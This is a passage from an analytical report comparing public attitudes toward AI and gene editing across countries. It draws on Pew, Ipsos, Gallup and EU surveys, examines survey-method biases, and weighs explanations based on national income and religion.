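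The review also reports that consumers tend to prefer conventional food to edited food, and edited food to food with genes from another species. The gap between edited and GM food may be large in South Korea. *Heat shock-responsive genes in Brassica napus*, a 2026 review of research on oilseed rape, reports that Oh and Lee found about 70% of people there willing to buy gene-edited food, more than would buy GM food. People who say in a survey that they would buy edited food may still hesitate in a shop, but the result suggests that opinions on GM food are a poor guide to opinions on edited food.

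*European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (European Commission, 2025) reports the EU's latest broad survey, conducted in September and October 2024 with 34,207 people in the 27 member states and eight other European countries. Interviewers asked about "biotechnology and genetic engineering" as a single field. Across the EU, 67% expected the field to have a positive effect on people's way of life over the next 20 years. The share was highest in Finland (81%) and Sweden (80%). It was 49% in Romania and 43% in Austria, where another 43% expected a negative effect.

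Swedes' support for gene technology depends heavily on what they are asked. Four in five expected good things from genetic engineering in general, but fewer than one in three had approved of research into changing people's genes in a Pew survey. Genetic engineering in general includes new medicines and hardier crops, which are easier to like than altering human beings.

The EU figure was three points lower than in 2021. The steepest falls, of 13 to 16 points, were in Estonia, Portugal, Lithuania and Luxembourg. In all four countries, the 2021 survey used a completely different method because of the pandemic. The European Commission advises caution with such comparisons, and falls this large may reflect the change in method more than any shift in opinion.

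### Whether the same countries favour both technologies

Pew's 2019–20 survey described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour and asked whether its development had mostly been good or bad for society. A median of 53% said good and 33% said bad. In most publics, whether AI or gene editing had more support depended on what the gene editing was for. In all 20 publics, more people thought AI was good than approved of gene-editing research. But in every public except Japan, Singapore and South Korea, even more people approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a disease.

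Because the two questions differ so much, the order of the countries is more informative than the percentages. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders on the usual scale from −1 to +1. Each public gets a rank from 1 to 20 on each question, and publics with equal figures share the average of their ranks. If d is the difference between a public's two ranks and n is the number of publics, then:

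rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Publics that approve of gene-editing research tend to be more favourable to AI. The rank correlation between the two across 20 publics is 0.59. The squared differences in rank add up to 548, so the calculation is 1 − (6 × 548) / 7,980. If there were no true relationship, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.45 in either direction only one time in twenty.

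Nearly all of this correlation comes from India, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which take the first four places on both lists. Among the other 16 publics, the correlation is only about 0.21, which chance could easily produce. Part of the reason is that ten of them lie between 28% and 34% on research, so a few points of sampling error could move a country several places.

The link with views of AI is weaker for editing babies' genes. The rank correlation is 0.42 for raising intelligence, 0.30 for lowering the risk of later disease and only 0.08 for treating a disease at birth. Knowing how a public views AI gives almost no clue to how it views this last use.

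Japan most clearly combines support for AI with wariness of gene editing. It ranked fifth in the share of people calling AI good for society, at 65%, but last in approval of editing babies for each of the three purposes. It also had the lowest approval of research on pregnancy technologies, at 56%. Yet 58% of Japanese people said science had mostly had a positive effect on society, one of the highest shares in the survey, so they aren't suspicious of science in general. Majorities in Italy and Sweden also thought AI was good and called gene-editing research a misuse, but Italians strongly supported using gene editing to treat disease.

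France ranked last on both gene-editing research and AI, but tied for third on using gene editing to treat disease. Only 37% of French respondents thought AI had been good for society, while 78% approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious condition. The United Kingdom ranked fifth on gene-editing research and near the bottom on AI. Its research ranking overstates British support, because the country was only a few points above the middle of the list and 58% of Britons called the research a misuse.

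Some ranks depend on how the answers are counted. Poland came second to last on AI, with 38% calling it good, but only 28% of Poles called it bad, compared with 44% of Americans. Another 23% of Poles volunteered that it was both. If publics are ranked by the share calling AI good minus the share calling it bad, Poland rises to the middle of the list. Counting answers this way hardly changes the correlation between views of AI and views of gene-editing research, which becomes 0.55.

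The order may also have shifted since 2019–20. South Korea and India, which ranked near the top on AI in that survey, were the least concerned when Pew asked a different question about AI in 2025. Italy ranked eighth of 20 in the earlier survey but tied with the United States as the most concerned in 2025. The best recent survey of views on both technologies is the EU's from 2024, which covers only Europe. Austria and Romania were among the least positive about both genetic engineering and AI, and Portugal and Türkiye were among the most positive about both. Europeans as a whole expected more good from genetic engineering (67%) than from AI (55%), and their optimism about AI had fallen by six points since 2021, twice as much as their optimism about genetic engineering.

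## How much of the difference comes from the surveys themselves

A survey can make countries with similar views look different, or hide real differences between countries. Errors distort these comparisons when they are larger in some countries than in others. An error that is similar everywhere, such as the one caused by the ambiguous word "baby" in Pew's gene-editing question, does little harm.

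### Who answers

Ipsos's online panels can make middle-income countries look more favorable to AI than they are, because the panels miss many of the people who worry most about it. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey also reached people who are never online, because it sent interviewers to homes in Brazil, India, Indonesia and seven other countries.

Pew's results by age show how an unrepresentative sample can create an apparent national difference. Brazilians and Americans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 48% and 50%. Among people under 35, the figures were 32% in Brazil and 47% in the US, so a survey of only that age group would have found a gap of 15 points instead of 2. Concern can vary even more with internet use. In Greece, 52% of people who go online less often were more concerned than excited, compared with 20% of those who are online almost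 constantly.

Pollsters can partly correct for this by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. But a 60-year-old Brazilian who has joined an online panel may not think like one who has never used a computer, and weighting can't add answers from people the survey didn't reach.

Panels that anyone can join also cause problems in rich countries. Roser excludes them from his comparison of American surveys and gives an extreme example. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

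### Middle answers and forced choices

Many people choose a middle answer when a survey question offers one, and the share who do varies by country. In Pew's 2025 survey, the share who were equally concerned and excited about AI ranged from 34% in Israel to 61% in South Korea. Some of this variation may come from habits in answering surveys, since researchers have long found that East Asians choose the middle of a scale more often than North Americans do.

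The middle answer narrows the measured gap between South Korea and the US. The two countries differ by 34 points in the share of people who are mainly concerned. Excluding people who chose the middle answer widens the gap to 41 points, with 42% of South Koreans and 83% of Americans concerned.

Roser compared five American surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The results show how much the form of a question matters within one country. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, while 52% were negative about AI and 9% were positive. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good; 55% said harm and 34% said good.

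The two negative figures differ by only three points, but the positive ones differ by 25. The middle answer seems to attract mainly people who would otherwise lean towards AI, though part of the gap may arise because people can expect AI to do good without being excited about it. Comparing Pew's figure for one country with a Quinnipiac-style figure for another could therefore show a 25-point difference in enthusiasm even if both publics held the same views. The direction of opinion, however, was the same in all five surveys.

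Gallup found that many people dislike having to choose between hope and worry about AI. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Interviewers asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. A woman in India answered that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant had few personal worries but feared for people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about several feelings.

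The choice of feelings included in a survey also affects how positive its results look. In Gallup's 37-country survey, an average of 72% of people said they felt curious about AI, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Sete a cada dez pessoas estão otimistas com IA* (2026), but a curious person may still expect AI to do harm. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 22% of people described themselves as cautious, 17% as concerned, 16% as optimistic and only 7% as excited. The choice of feelings helps explain why Gallup's results were so much more positive than Pew's.

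### Agreement and translation

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. In an American experiment in the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, and about 60% did. About 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. Researchers generally find this tendency stronger in countries with steep social hierarchies and strong group loyalties.

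Ipsos measures feelings about AI by asking people whether they agree with statements, so a habit of agreeing would raise the figures for both excitement and nervousness. Adding the two figures is a rough way to check for this habit. In the 2026 survey, 26% of Canadians were excited and 67% were nervous, a total of 93. In Brazil, 52% were excited and 41% were nervous, which also makes 93. If Brazilians were more inclined to agree with any statement, their total should be higher. The check is imperfect because mixed feelings also raise the total, but the habit probably explains little of the difference between these two countries.

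Translation errors can bias a result in either direction, and surveys seldom measure them. The English word "nervous" suggests mild unease, while its closest Portuguese equivalent, "nervoso", can also mean irritable. Survey organisations often have a second translator translate the questionnaire back into English to catch mistakes, but this doesn't show whether two words are equally strong. The World Values Survey publishes one codebook for all languages, and Flanders and Nungsari warn that the codebook can't establish that the national versions of the survey's AI question are equivalent.

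People may misunderstand even a perfectly translated question if the idea is unfamiliar. In Gallup's test interviews, an abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped them, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Gallup now defines AI by its common uses and names tools that people in each country know. This should help more people understand the question, but it also means the question is no longer quite the same in every country.

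### People who have not heard of AI

In 2025, 49% of Kenyans and 43% of Indonesians told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read nothing about AI, compared with 5% of Americans. Survey organisations differ in how they treat such respondents.

Pew gave everyone a one-sentence description of AI and later asked how its growing use made them feel. Only 10% of Kenyans gave no answer, so at least 39% expressed a feeling about something they had just said they knew nothing about. In Indonesia, the figure was at least 38%. These people may have been reacting to the description, or to machines in general.

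In its 2026 survey, Gallup asked only people who were aware of AI about their attitudes toward it, so its results for countries such as Kenya describe only the better-informed part of the public. This probably makes those countries look more enthusiastic than they are, because in many places people who know more about AI are more excited by it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

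The World Values Survey records "not heard of AI" as a separate answer, and whether researchers include the people who gave it can change how countries rank. In Flanders and Nungsari's data, among people who gave a usable answer, 66% were favourable to AI across Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, compared with 61% across ten mostly rich countries. Counting people who had not heard of AI lowers the figures to about 54% and 57%, which reverses the order.

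"Don't know" is harder to interpret, because it may come from someone who has never heard of AI or from someone who has thought about it and is undecided. Flanders and Nungsari estimated how many people in each country can judge AI:

share able to judge = (good + bad) / (good + bad + not heard)

This calculation leaves out everyone who said "don't know". If researchers count them as unable to judge, the denominator grows and the share falls. In one country it falls by 32.4 percentage points, which is possible only if at least about a third of respondents said "don't know". This changes the estimated share of people who can judge AI, but not the split between "good" and "bad" among those who do.

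Two countries, Morocco and Singapore, recorded no "not heard" answers. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that the questionnaire or its translation may explain this. It is unlikely that every Moroccan respondent had heard of AI when so many Egyptians and Indonesians had not.

### Brazil in two surveys

Brazil shows how these problems combine. It was one of the most worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, with 48% of Brazilians more concerned than excited, 37% equally concerned and excited, and 10% more excited. A year later, Ipsos found that more Brazilians were excited (52%) than nervous (41%).

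Timing is the least likely cause. Ipsos' 2025 survey took place during the period of Pew's interviews, according to Stanford HAI's dates, and attitudes worldwide hardly changed between that Ipsos survey and the next. For timing to explain the difference, Brazilian opinion would have had to move far towards AI in about a year. The largest one-year changes in the series described earlier were 13 and 14 points, both towards more worry.

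The form of the question matters more. People who told Pew they were "equally concerned and excited" could truthfully tell Ipsos that they were excited, nervous or both. To make the surveys more comparable, the table counts this group with those who were mainly concerned and leaves out people who gave Pew no answer.

| Country | At least as concerned as excited (Pew Research Center, 2025) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | Difference |
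|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 89% | 41% | 48 points |
| Israel | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Canada | 91% | 67% | 24 points |
| Australia | 87% | 67% | 20 points |

Ipsos' figure is much lower in all four countries, presumably because "nervous" is a stronger word than "concerned". But the difference is at least 13 points larger in Brazil than in any of the other three.

The results for excitement are even harder to explain by wording. In Pew's survey, 49% of Brazilians and 55% of Canadians who answered were at least as excited as concerned. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of Brazilians and 26% of Canadians were excited. People in both countries were asked both questions, so the change between surveys must come from something that affects Brazil and Canada differently.

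The sample is the most likely explanation for the gap, though age alone would not account for it. If half of a Brazilian panel were under 35, 30% were aged 35 to 49 and the rest were older, Pew's age figures imply that 44% would be mainly concerned, only four points below the figure for the true age mix. But panel members also differ from other Brazilians in education and internet access. In Brazil, 30% of the people Pew interviewed had heard nothing about AI, and an online panel would include few of them. The published figures can't be used to separate the effect of the sample from that of translation.

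Pew's figures better represent the views of all Brazilian adults because its sample includes people who are offline. Ipsos's figures may still be accurate for urban Brazilians who are online.

### Making answers comparable

One remedy is an anchoring vignette, in which the interviewer describes an invented person and asks respondents to rate that person on the same scale they use for themselves. A survey on AI might describe Maria, who uses a chatbot at work but expects it to replace her within five years, and ask how concerned Maria is. If people in one country call Maria "very concerned" and people in another call her "somewhat concerned", they are using the words differently. Researchers can then record whether each respondent is more or less concerned than Maria, and compare the results between countries.

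In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues used this method to study how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the same invented characters. The method assumes that people in different countries understand each story in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the characters. Fear of criticising the government can also distort answers, and anchoring doesn't remove that distortion. The method also makes a questionnaire longer, which is expensive in a survey of 30 countries.

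Another remedy is to test whether a scale means the same everywhere, which statisticians call testing measurement invariance. It requires several questions about the same attitude. For each question and country, the model is:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + error

The attitude is the underlying view that all the questions measure. Each question has a weight, which is how strongly its answers reflect the attitude, and a starting point, which is the answer expected from someone who scores zero on the attitude. Researchers first check that the same questions group together in every country. If each question's weight is also the same across countries, they can compare how the attitude relates to other factors, such as age. To compare national averages, they need each question's starting point to be the same as well.

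Suppose two countries have the same average attitude of 3, and the weight is 1 in both. A mild translation of one question moves its starting point from 0 to 0.4 in the second country, so the average answers to it are 3.0 and 3.4. Researchers can identify the faulty question because the others show no such gap. But if a habit of agreeing raised every answer in the second country by 0.4, the result would look like a real difference in attitude. Mixing positive and negative statements helps to catch that error. Neither check is possible with a single question on AI, such as the one in the World Values Survey.

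The simplest precaution is to rank countries only within one survey and then check whether other surveys put them in a similar order. This removes wording effects that are the same in every country. It doesn't remove the bias of online panels, because that bias is larger in Brazil than in Canada. Pew's method also varies by country. In its 2025 survey, most Americans and Australians answered on a screen, while people elsewhere spoke to an interviewer, and some people may express more worry when they aren't speaking to someone. But Italians and Greeks, who answered by telephone, were about as concerned as Americans and Australians.

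### The contrasts that survive

The best-supported national contrast is between North America and India. Americans and Canadians were far more likely than Indians to be mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, which included Indians who are offline. A quarter of Indians gave no answer, but leaving them out raises the concerned share from 19% to 26%, still well below Canada's 45%. The US and Canada were also the most negative, and India among the most positive, when the Public First poll asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans and Canadians were also among the most pessimistic in a 34-country survey described in Folha de S.Paulo's *A surpreendente popularidade da IA* (2026).

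The contrast between the US and South Korea also holds, since it grows when the middle answer is left out. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* places English-speaking countries among the most sceptical and South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria among the least, but it uses Pew's question and so adds little independent evidence. Israel's low level of worry holds too, as it appears in both Pew's and Ipsos' results. Nigeria was the most positive country in Public First's poll, and only 24% of Nigerians in Pew's were mainly concerned, though a third had heard nothing about AI.

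India still leads in support for gene editing research when missing answers are excluded, because approval there rises from 56% to about 70%.

The positions of France, Germany and Brazil are less certain because they depend on which survey one uses. France and Germany were among the five most negative countries in Public First's poll, but in Pew's survey the French were close to the median for concern and the Germans were below it. Brazil was among the most positive countries in Public First's poll but among the most concerned in Pew's.

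Indonesia's reputation for enthusiasm about AI comes largely from online panels. Ipsos ranks Indonesians among the most excited people in the world, but of those Pew interviewed at home, only 14% were mainly excited and 32% were mainly concerned, both slightly below the 25-country medians. Ipsos's finding that 83% of Chinese people are excited also comes from an online panel, and Pew's 2025 survey did not include China. Chinese internet users may well be as excited as Ipsos reports, but the figure is weak evidence of how far China as a whole differs from Canada.

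## Economic development and expected gains

Most of the countries where people worry most about AI are rich, while India, where several surveys find favourable views, is far poorer. The oldest explanation for this kind of pattern is that people welcome technology while it is lifting them out of poverty and become more selective once they are comfortable. Sociologists developed this idea decades before ChatGPT, largely to explain attitudes to science and industrial hazards.

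### Why prosperity might make people warier

In a poor country, or one where incomes are rising fast, new technology tends to arrive along with electricity, paid work and better medicine, so people come to associate it with growth. Any further gain is worth a lot to them, and they have little wealth or security to lose. As the country gets richer, each further gain matters less, people have more to protect, and they begin to mind harms they once put up with, such as pollution. People in richer countries should therefore be less accepting of the same technology, even when the risks are the same.

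Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. An extra $1,000 a year raises the logarithm of a $2,000 income by 0.41 and that of a $50,000 income by only 0.02, so it is worth about twenty times as much to the poorer person. But if AI raised every income by 10%, both people would benefit equally, because equal percentage changes have equal effects on a logarithm. Losing half their income would also be equally bad for both. Diminishing returns therefore can't explain why poorer countries would be more accepting of AI unless those countries expect proportionally larger gains, or people in rich countries care more about things that money doesn't buy.

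In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), Ronald Inglehart, the American political scientist who later led the World Values Survey, proposed that people value most what is scarce and that their priorities form largely in youth. Generations that grow up in security therefore put less weight on economic growth and more on self-expression and quality of life. He later argued that people in rich societies were also losing faith in science and technology as the answer to their problems. If he is right, national attitudes should change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

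The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that the dangers had changed as well as the values. His *Risk Society* (1986) argues that industrial societies are mainly occupied with sharing out wealth until they overcome serious want, and then turn to sharing out the hazards that their own industry and science have produced, such as radiation and toxic chemicals. Ordinary people can't see these hazards and depend on experts to detect them, although experts also helped to create them. Beck thought poor countries were no safer, but that visible hunger there crowded out concern about invisible risks.

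In the 1990s John Durant, Martin Bauer and colleagues used these ideas to predict how survey results would differ between countries. Under their post-industrial hypothesis, people in an industrialising country associate science with progress, and the few who know much about it are its strongest supporters. In a post-industrial country, where most people work in services, more people know some science, but they take its benefits for granted and judge each application separately. Post-industrial countries should therefore have higher average knowledge, lower average support, and a weaker link between a person's knowledge and their support. The results of a 1989 European survey broadly fitted this hypothesis, as people in richer member states knew more about science and expected less of it.

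Wider tests seem to support the hypothesis for national averages but not for individuals. The sociologists Anne Price and Lindsey Peterson (2016) compared attitudes to science across countries and found them less favourable in more developed ones. But when Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries, they found that people who knew more about science were slightly more positive about it, and that this link varied little between countries and more between fields of science.

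Attitudes to vaccines are a good example of the pattern in the averages. In the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey of more than 140 countries for a British health charity, 95% of people in South Asia agreed that vaccines were safe, compared with 59% in Western Europe. The gain from a vaccine is obvious where parents have seen measles kill children. In Western Europe, vaccination has made the disease so rare that a small risk of side effects can worry parents more than measles does.

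### High-income and middle-income countries in 2026

Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of 37 countries compares views of AI in high-income and middle-income countries. It uses the World Bank's income classes, which are based on gross national income per person. The high-income class starts at roughly $14,000 a year, so Hungary and Singapore are in the same group.

Lippert reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%) had the largest shares of people more concerned than excited about AI, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey. Brazil is the only middle-income country of the four.

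The contrast is sharper on jobs. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure, TechSpot reports. In Australia and South Korea 76% expected fewer jobs, as did 71% in the United States, up seven points from two years earlier. "Fewer" was the most common answer in all but three countries, all middle-income. In Nigeria 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, while in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was more common than "fewer".

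In every country surveyed, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. According to АПН, the share expecting a wider gap was highest in South Korea (54%), Australia (52%) and the United States (46%). In most countries, no more than 10% expected a narrower gap. Pakistan had the highest share expecting one, at 24%.

These results fit the idea that people in rich countries see less to gain from AI, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people there have heard more about it. According to The News International, Pew Research Center found a strong correlation between income per person and awareness of AI in 2025, and Pew's Moira Fagan linked awareness to the expectation of job losses. Within many middle-income countries, too, richer and better educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, mostly because others are more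 often unsure.

However, awareness can't explain the gap in enthusiasm. People who have heard more about AI tend to be more excited by it, so if awareness were the cause, people in rich countries would be more excited than people in poor ones.

Exposure to AI at work is another possible cause. Chatbots do office work, which is more common in rich countries. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. In the Public First poll of 15 countries, concern about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level workers was especially strong in advanced economies, according to GZERO Media. An Australian accountant who has watched a chatbot do her work may expect job losses regardless of her views on economic growth.

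### Expecting job losses and fearing them

Another international survey appears to show the reverse of Pew's pattern. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports net concern about AI-driven job losses, presumably the share of people who are worried minus the share who aren't. Net concern was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. It was highest in the Philippines, at +61, followed by India at +40 and Indonesia at +36. Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark were all below −40.

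Bautista and colleagues also found that worry about jobs was highest in the Philippines and among the lowest in Finland. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 64% of people in Thailand expected to lose their own job to AI, compared with 14% in the Netherlands.

The surveys probably disagree because Pew asked people for a forecast about their country, while the others asked how worried or threatened they felt. A Dutch employee may well expect AI to reduce employment without worrying much about it. If she loses her job, unemployment insurance pays 75% of her earlier wage for two months and then 70%, up to a ceiling. About half of Thai workers have informal jobs, which carry no such insurance. The Express Tribune also reports that financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs.

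People in poorer countries own less, but losing a job can hurt them more, so they don't necessarily have less to lose from AI. If they are still more enthusiastic about it, the reason must be what they hope to gain.

In the Ipsos survey, 77% of people in China expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with 14% in Canada. Americans were the most likely of the 32 publics to expect it to make their economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. A 2026 youth survey by the charity Restless Development and academics from Makerere and Cambridge universities found that nearly 80% of participants in ten African and South Asian countries expected AI to improve their education and learning, according to Stuff. A free tutor on a phone is a bigger improvement where teachers and textbooks are scarce.

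The Ipsos gap on the economy is 63 points, wider than the 57-point gap on excitement. Expectations about the economy may therefore drive excitement, but excitement could also shape expectations, since people who like AI for other reasons will tend to say it helps the economy. The Chinese figures on both questions come from an online panel.

People can fear losing their jobs to AI and still be enthusiastic about it, because the fear and the enthusiasm concern different effects. A Thai bookkeeper may expect AI to replace her but also to bring investment to her country and better schooling to her children. Someone whose parents left farming for factory work may see changing jobs as part of getting ahead. In addition, Ipsos' questions about excitement concern AI products and services, which people encounter as customers.

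In 2026, 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, but only 16% had been mainly concerned about AI a year earlier. If concern was still at about that level in 2026, at least 60% of South Koreans expected job losses without being mainly concerned about AI.

### Income and approval in 20 publics

Testing how well income predicts where countries rank requires data from every country in a survey, because picking only the extremes would exaggerate the link. Pew's 2019–20 survey is suitable because it didn't rely on online panels. The table ranks its 20 publics by the share calling AI good for society and by 2019 GDP per person, which is rounded to the nearest thousand dollars and not adjusted for local prices.

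| Public | Income per person | Rank on income | Rank on calling AI good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $66,000 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | $65,000 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Australia | $55,000 | 3 | 12 |
| Netherlands | $52,000 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Sweden | $52,000 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Germany | $47,000 | 6 | 14.5 |
| Canada | $46,000 | 7 | 16.5 |
| United Kingdom | $43,000 | 8 | 16.5 |
| France | $40,000 | 9.5 | 20 |
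| Japan | $40,000 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Italy | $34,000 | 11 | 8 |
| South Korea | $32,000 | 12 | 2 |
| Spain | $30,000 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Taiwan | $26,000 | 14 | 4 |
| Czech Republic | $24,000 | 15 | 18 |
| Poland | $16,000 | 16 | 19 |
| Russia | $12,000 | 17 | 11 |
| Malaysia | $11,000 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Brazil | $9,000 | 19 | 9.5 |
| India | $2,000 | 20 | 3 |

Income was almost unrelated to how favourably publics viewed AI. The squared differences between the income and favourability ranks add up to 1,435.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 1,435.5) / 7,980, or −0.08. If richer publics were less favourable, the correlation would be clearly negative.

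Singapore and South Korea are the obvious exceptions, since both are rich and people there like AI. Excluding them and re-ranking the other 18 publics changes the correlation to −0.26, which is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would often produce a correlation that large. Excluding India as well brings it back to −0.12.

This is a weak test, because only four of the 20 publics (India, Brazil, Malaysia and Russia) were middle-income at the time and none was low-income. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Still, countries also ranked differently on expected job losses in those years. Taipei Times (2018) reported that when Pew asked people in ten countries about automation, Americans were the least likely to expect significant job losses, at 65%, while people in Greece, South Africa and Argentina were the most certain of them. By 2026, Americans were the third most likely of 37 publics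 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The two questions differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the change in the Americans' position suggests that part of the income divide is recent. The generational turnover Inglehart describes is too slow to produce that change, or to explain why nervousness jumped between 2022 and 2023, when average incomes hardly moved. Exposure to chatbots at work fits the timing better. Prosperity may still affect how a public reacts to a new technology.

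### Rich enthusiasts and the status quo

The theory allows for enthusiasm where incomes are rising fast, which could explain why some rich countries are exceptions. After inflation, income per person has grown more than twentyfold in South Korea since 1960 and more than tenfold in Singapore. Older people there have seen technology and prosperity arrive together. Slow growth could also explain why people in some other countries are worried. Brazilian incomes have barely risen since 2013, Italy's economy has hardly grown since 2000, and Greece lost about a quarter of its output after the 2008 financial crisis.

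Other countries don't fit this pattern. Incomes in the United States have grown faster than in most rich countries since 2010, yet Americans are among the most worried about AI. Polish incomes more than doubled between 1990 and 2019, but Poland is second to last in the table. Israel is rich, yet Israelis are unusually relaxed about AI. TechSpot names Israel as the only country in Pew's 2026 survey where more people are excited than concerned, while АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh and South Korea.

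Income also does little to explain why so many of the worried rich countries are English-speaking. Ipsos finds that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries. The Netherlands and Germany are about as rich, and in Pew's 2025 survey Germans were less concerned than the public in the median country.

Ipsos explains its 2026 results differently, as a divide between publics that want to defend the status quo and publics that want to change it. The two explanations overlap because rich countries have more to defend. They differ on rich countries where people want change and poor countries where people are content. If Ipsos is right, a rich public that badly wants change should welcome AI.

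The United States does not fit this idea easily. In a 2021 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans wanted major changes to their economic system or a complete reform of it, yet Americans are wary of AI. They may want other changes, such as cheaper health care, and see AI as a change that companies are imposing on them. Singapore is also a poor fit. Ipsos' regular polls find Singaporeans among the most likely to think that their country is heading in the right direction, and the French among the least likely. By this reasoning, Singaporeans should be more inclined than the French to defend what they have, but they are far more positive about AI.

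The idea would fit almost any result if being content with a constantly changing country, as Singaporeans may be, counted as being content with the status quo. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they want their society to change and what they think of AI, then compare their answers with those of others in the same country.

Comparing age groups gives a rough check in the meantime. Young adults have less property and seniority to defend, and in most countries they are less concerned about AI than older people. But The News International reports that they are more likely than older people to expect job losses in countries as different as Canada, Sweden, India and Indonesia. АПН adds that recent growth in concern has come mainly from the young, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. People with little to defend evidently still worry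 when entry-level jobs look insecure.

### Gene editing

If prosperity makes people wary of new technology in general, approval of gene editing should fall with income too. The table uses Pew's 2019–20 figures for the same 20 publics to compare the median share answering "appropriate" in the 16 high-income publics with that in the four middle-income ones.

| Use of gene editing | High-income publics | Middle-income publics |
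|---|---|---|
| Research on changing people's genes | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Treating a serious disease at birth | 69.5% | 68% |
| Lowering the risk of later disease | 59.5% | 63% |
| Making a baby more intelligent | 12% | 35.5% |

Across the 20 publics, income per person has no clear relationship with the first three, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.09. The correlation for raising intelligence is −0.51, which is stronger than chance would usually produce.

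Expected gains can explain why national income might affect support for gene editing to raise intelligence more than support for editing to cure disease. A serious illness in a newborn is as terrible for a rich family as for a poor one, so the value of a cure doesn't shrink as incomes rise. Greater intelligence is partly a way to get ahead, which may matter more where a good job separates a comfortable life from a precarious one. The evidence is thin, though. Russians were barely more favourable to editing for intelligence than Americans, and Taiwan and Singapore, both high-income, were more favourable than Brazil. A high value placed on exam success doesn't readily explain the results in Taiwan and Singapore, because South Koreans compete just as fiercely for university places and few of them approved.

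The theory does worse with GM food and with biotechnology in general. Indians and Russians were far more likely than Australians to call GM food unsafe, although the theory should hold best for GM crops, because the cheap and plentiful food they promise matters most to the poor. In 2024, Finns and Swedes expected much more from genetic engineering than Romanians did, even though Romania is one of the European Union's poorer members. Austrians, who are about as rich as Finns, were even less hopeful than Romanians.

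## Religion

National income explains almost none of the variation in support for using gene editing to treat disease. Religious countries aren't consistently more cautious about gene editing than secular ones, although in many Western countries religious people are more cautious than their less religious neighbours. Several religions have firm teachings on what an embryo is and how far people may change the natural world, which may lead their followers to be cautious about gene editing. The strongest religious objection to gene editing doesn't apply to AI.

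### Religious reasons for and against gene editing

The most specific objection concerns embryos. The Catholic Church teaches that a human being must be respected as a person from conception, and many evangelical Protestants agree. To develop heritable editing, scientists make embryos and destroy many of them. For someone who regards each embryo as a person, curing one child can't justify this, however serious the disease. Trevor Stammers, a British bioethicist quoted in Christianity Today's *Engineered in His Image?* (2020), says most researchers see creating and destroying embryos as unavoidable. The objection doesn't apply to a treatment like Casgevy, which uses the patient's own blood cells.

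Other believers object to altering what God has made. Many Christians hold that God created humans in his own image, and some Muslims cite a verse of the Qur'an in which Satan vows to make people change God's creation. This objection is broader, since it could also cover animals and crops, but it is harder to define because surgery and plant breeding alter nature too. Nathan Barczi, a Massachusetts pastor, told Christianity Today that Christians still lack solid reasoning on why the doctrine of God's image should make them wary of heritable editing. He also asks whether the technique would be acceptable if scientists could develop it without destroying embryos. That could satisfy people who object only to the loss of embryos, but not those who object to altering creation.

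Religious authority could also affect whether people accept these technologies. They may follow their clergy without examining the arguments, or trust scientists less because they put scripture first. That could make them wary even of uses that no doctrine forbids. However, in the 2019–20 Pew survey of 20 publics, a median of 62% said their religious beliefs rarely or never conflicted with science.

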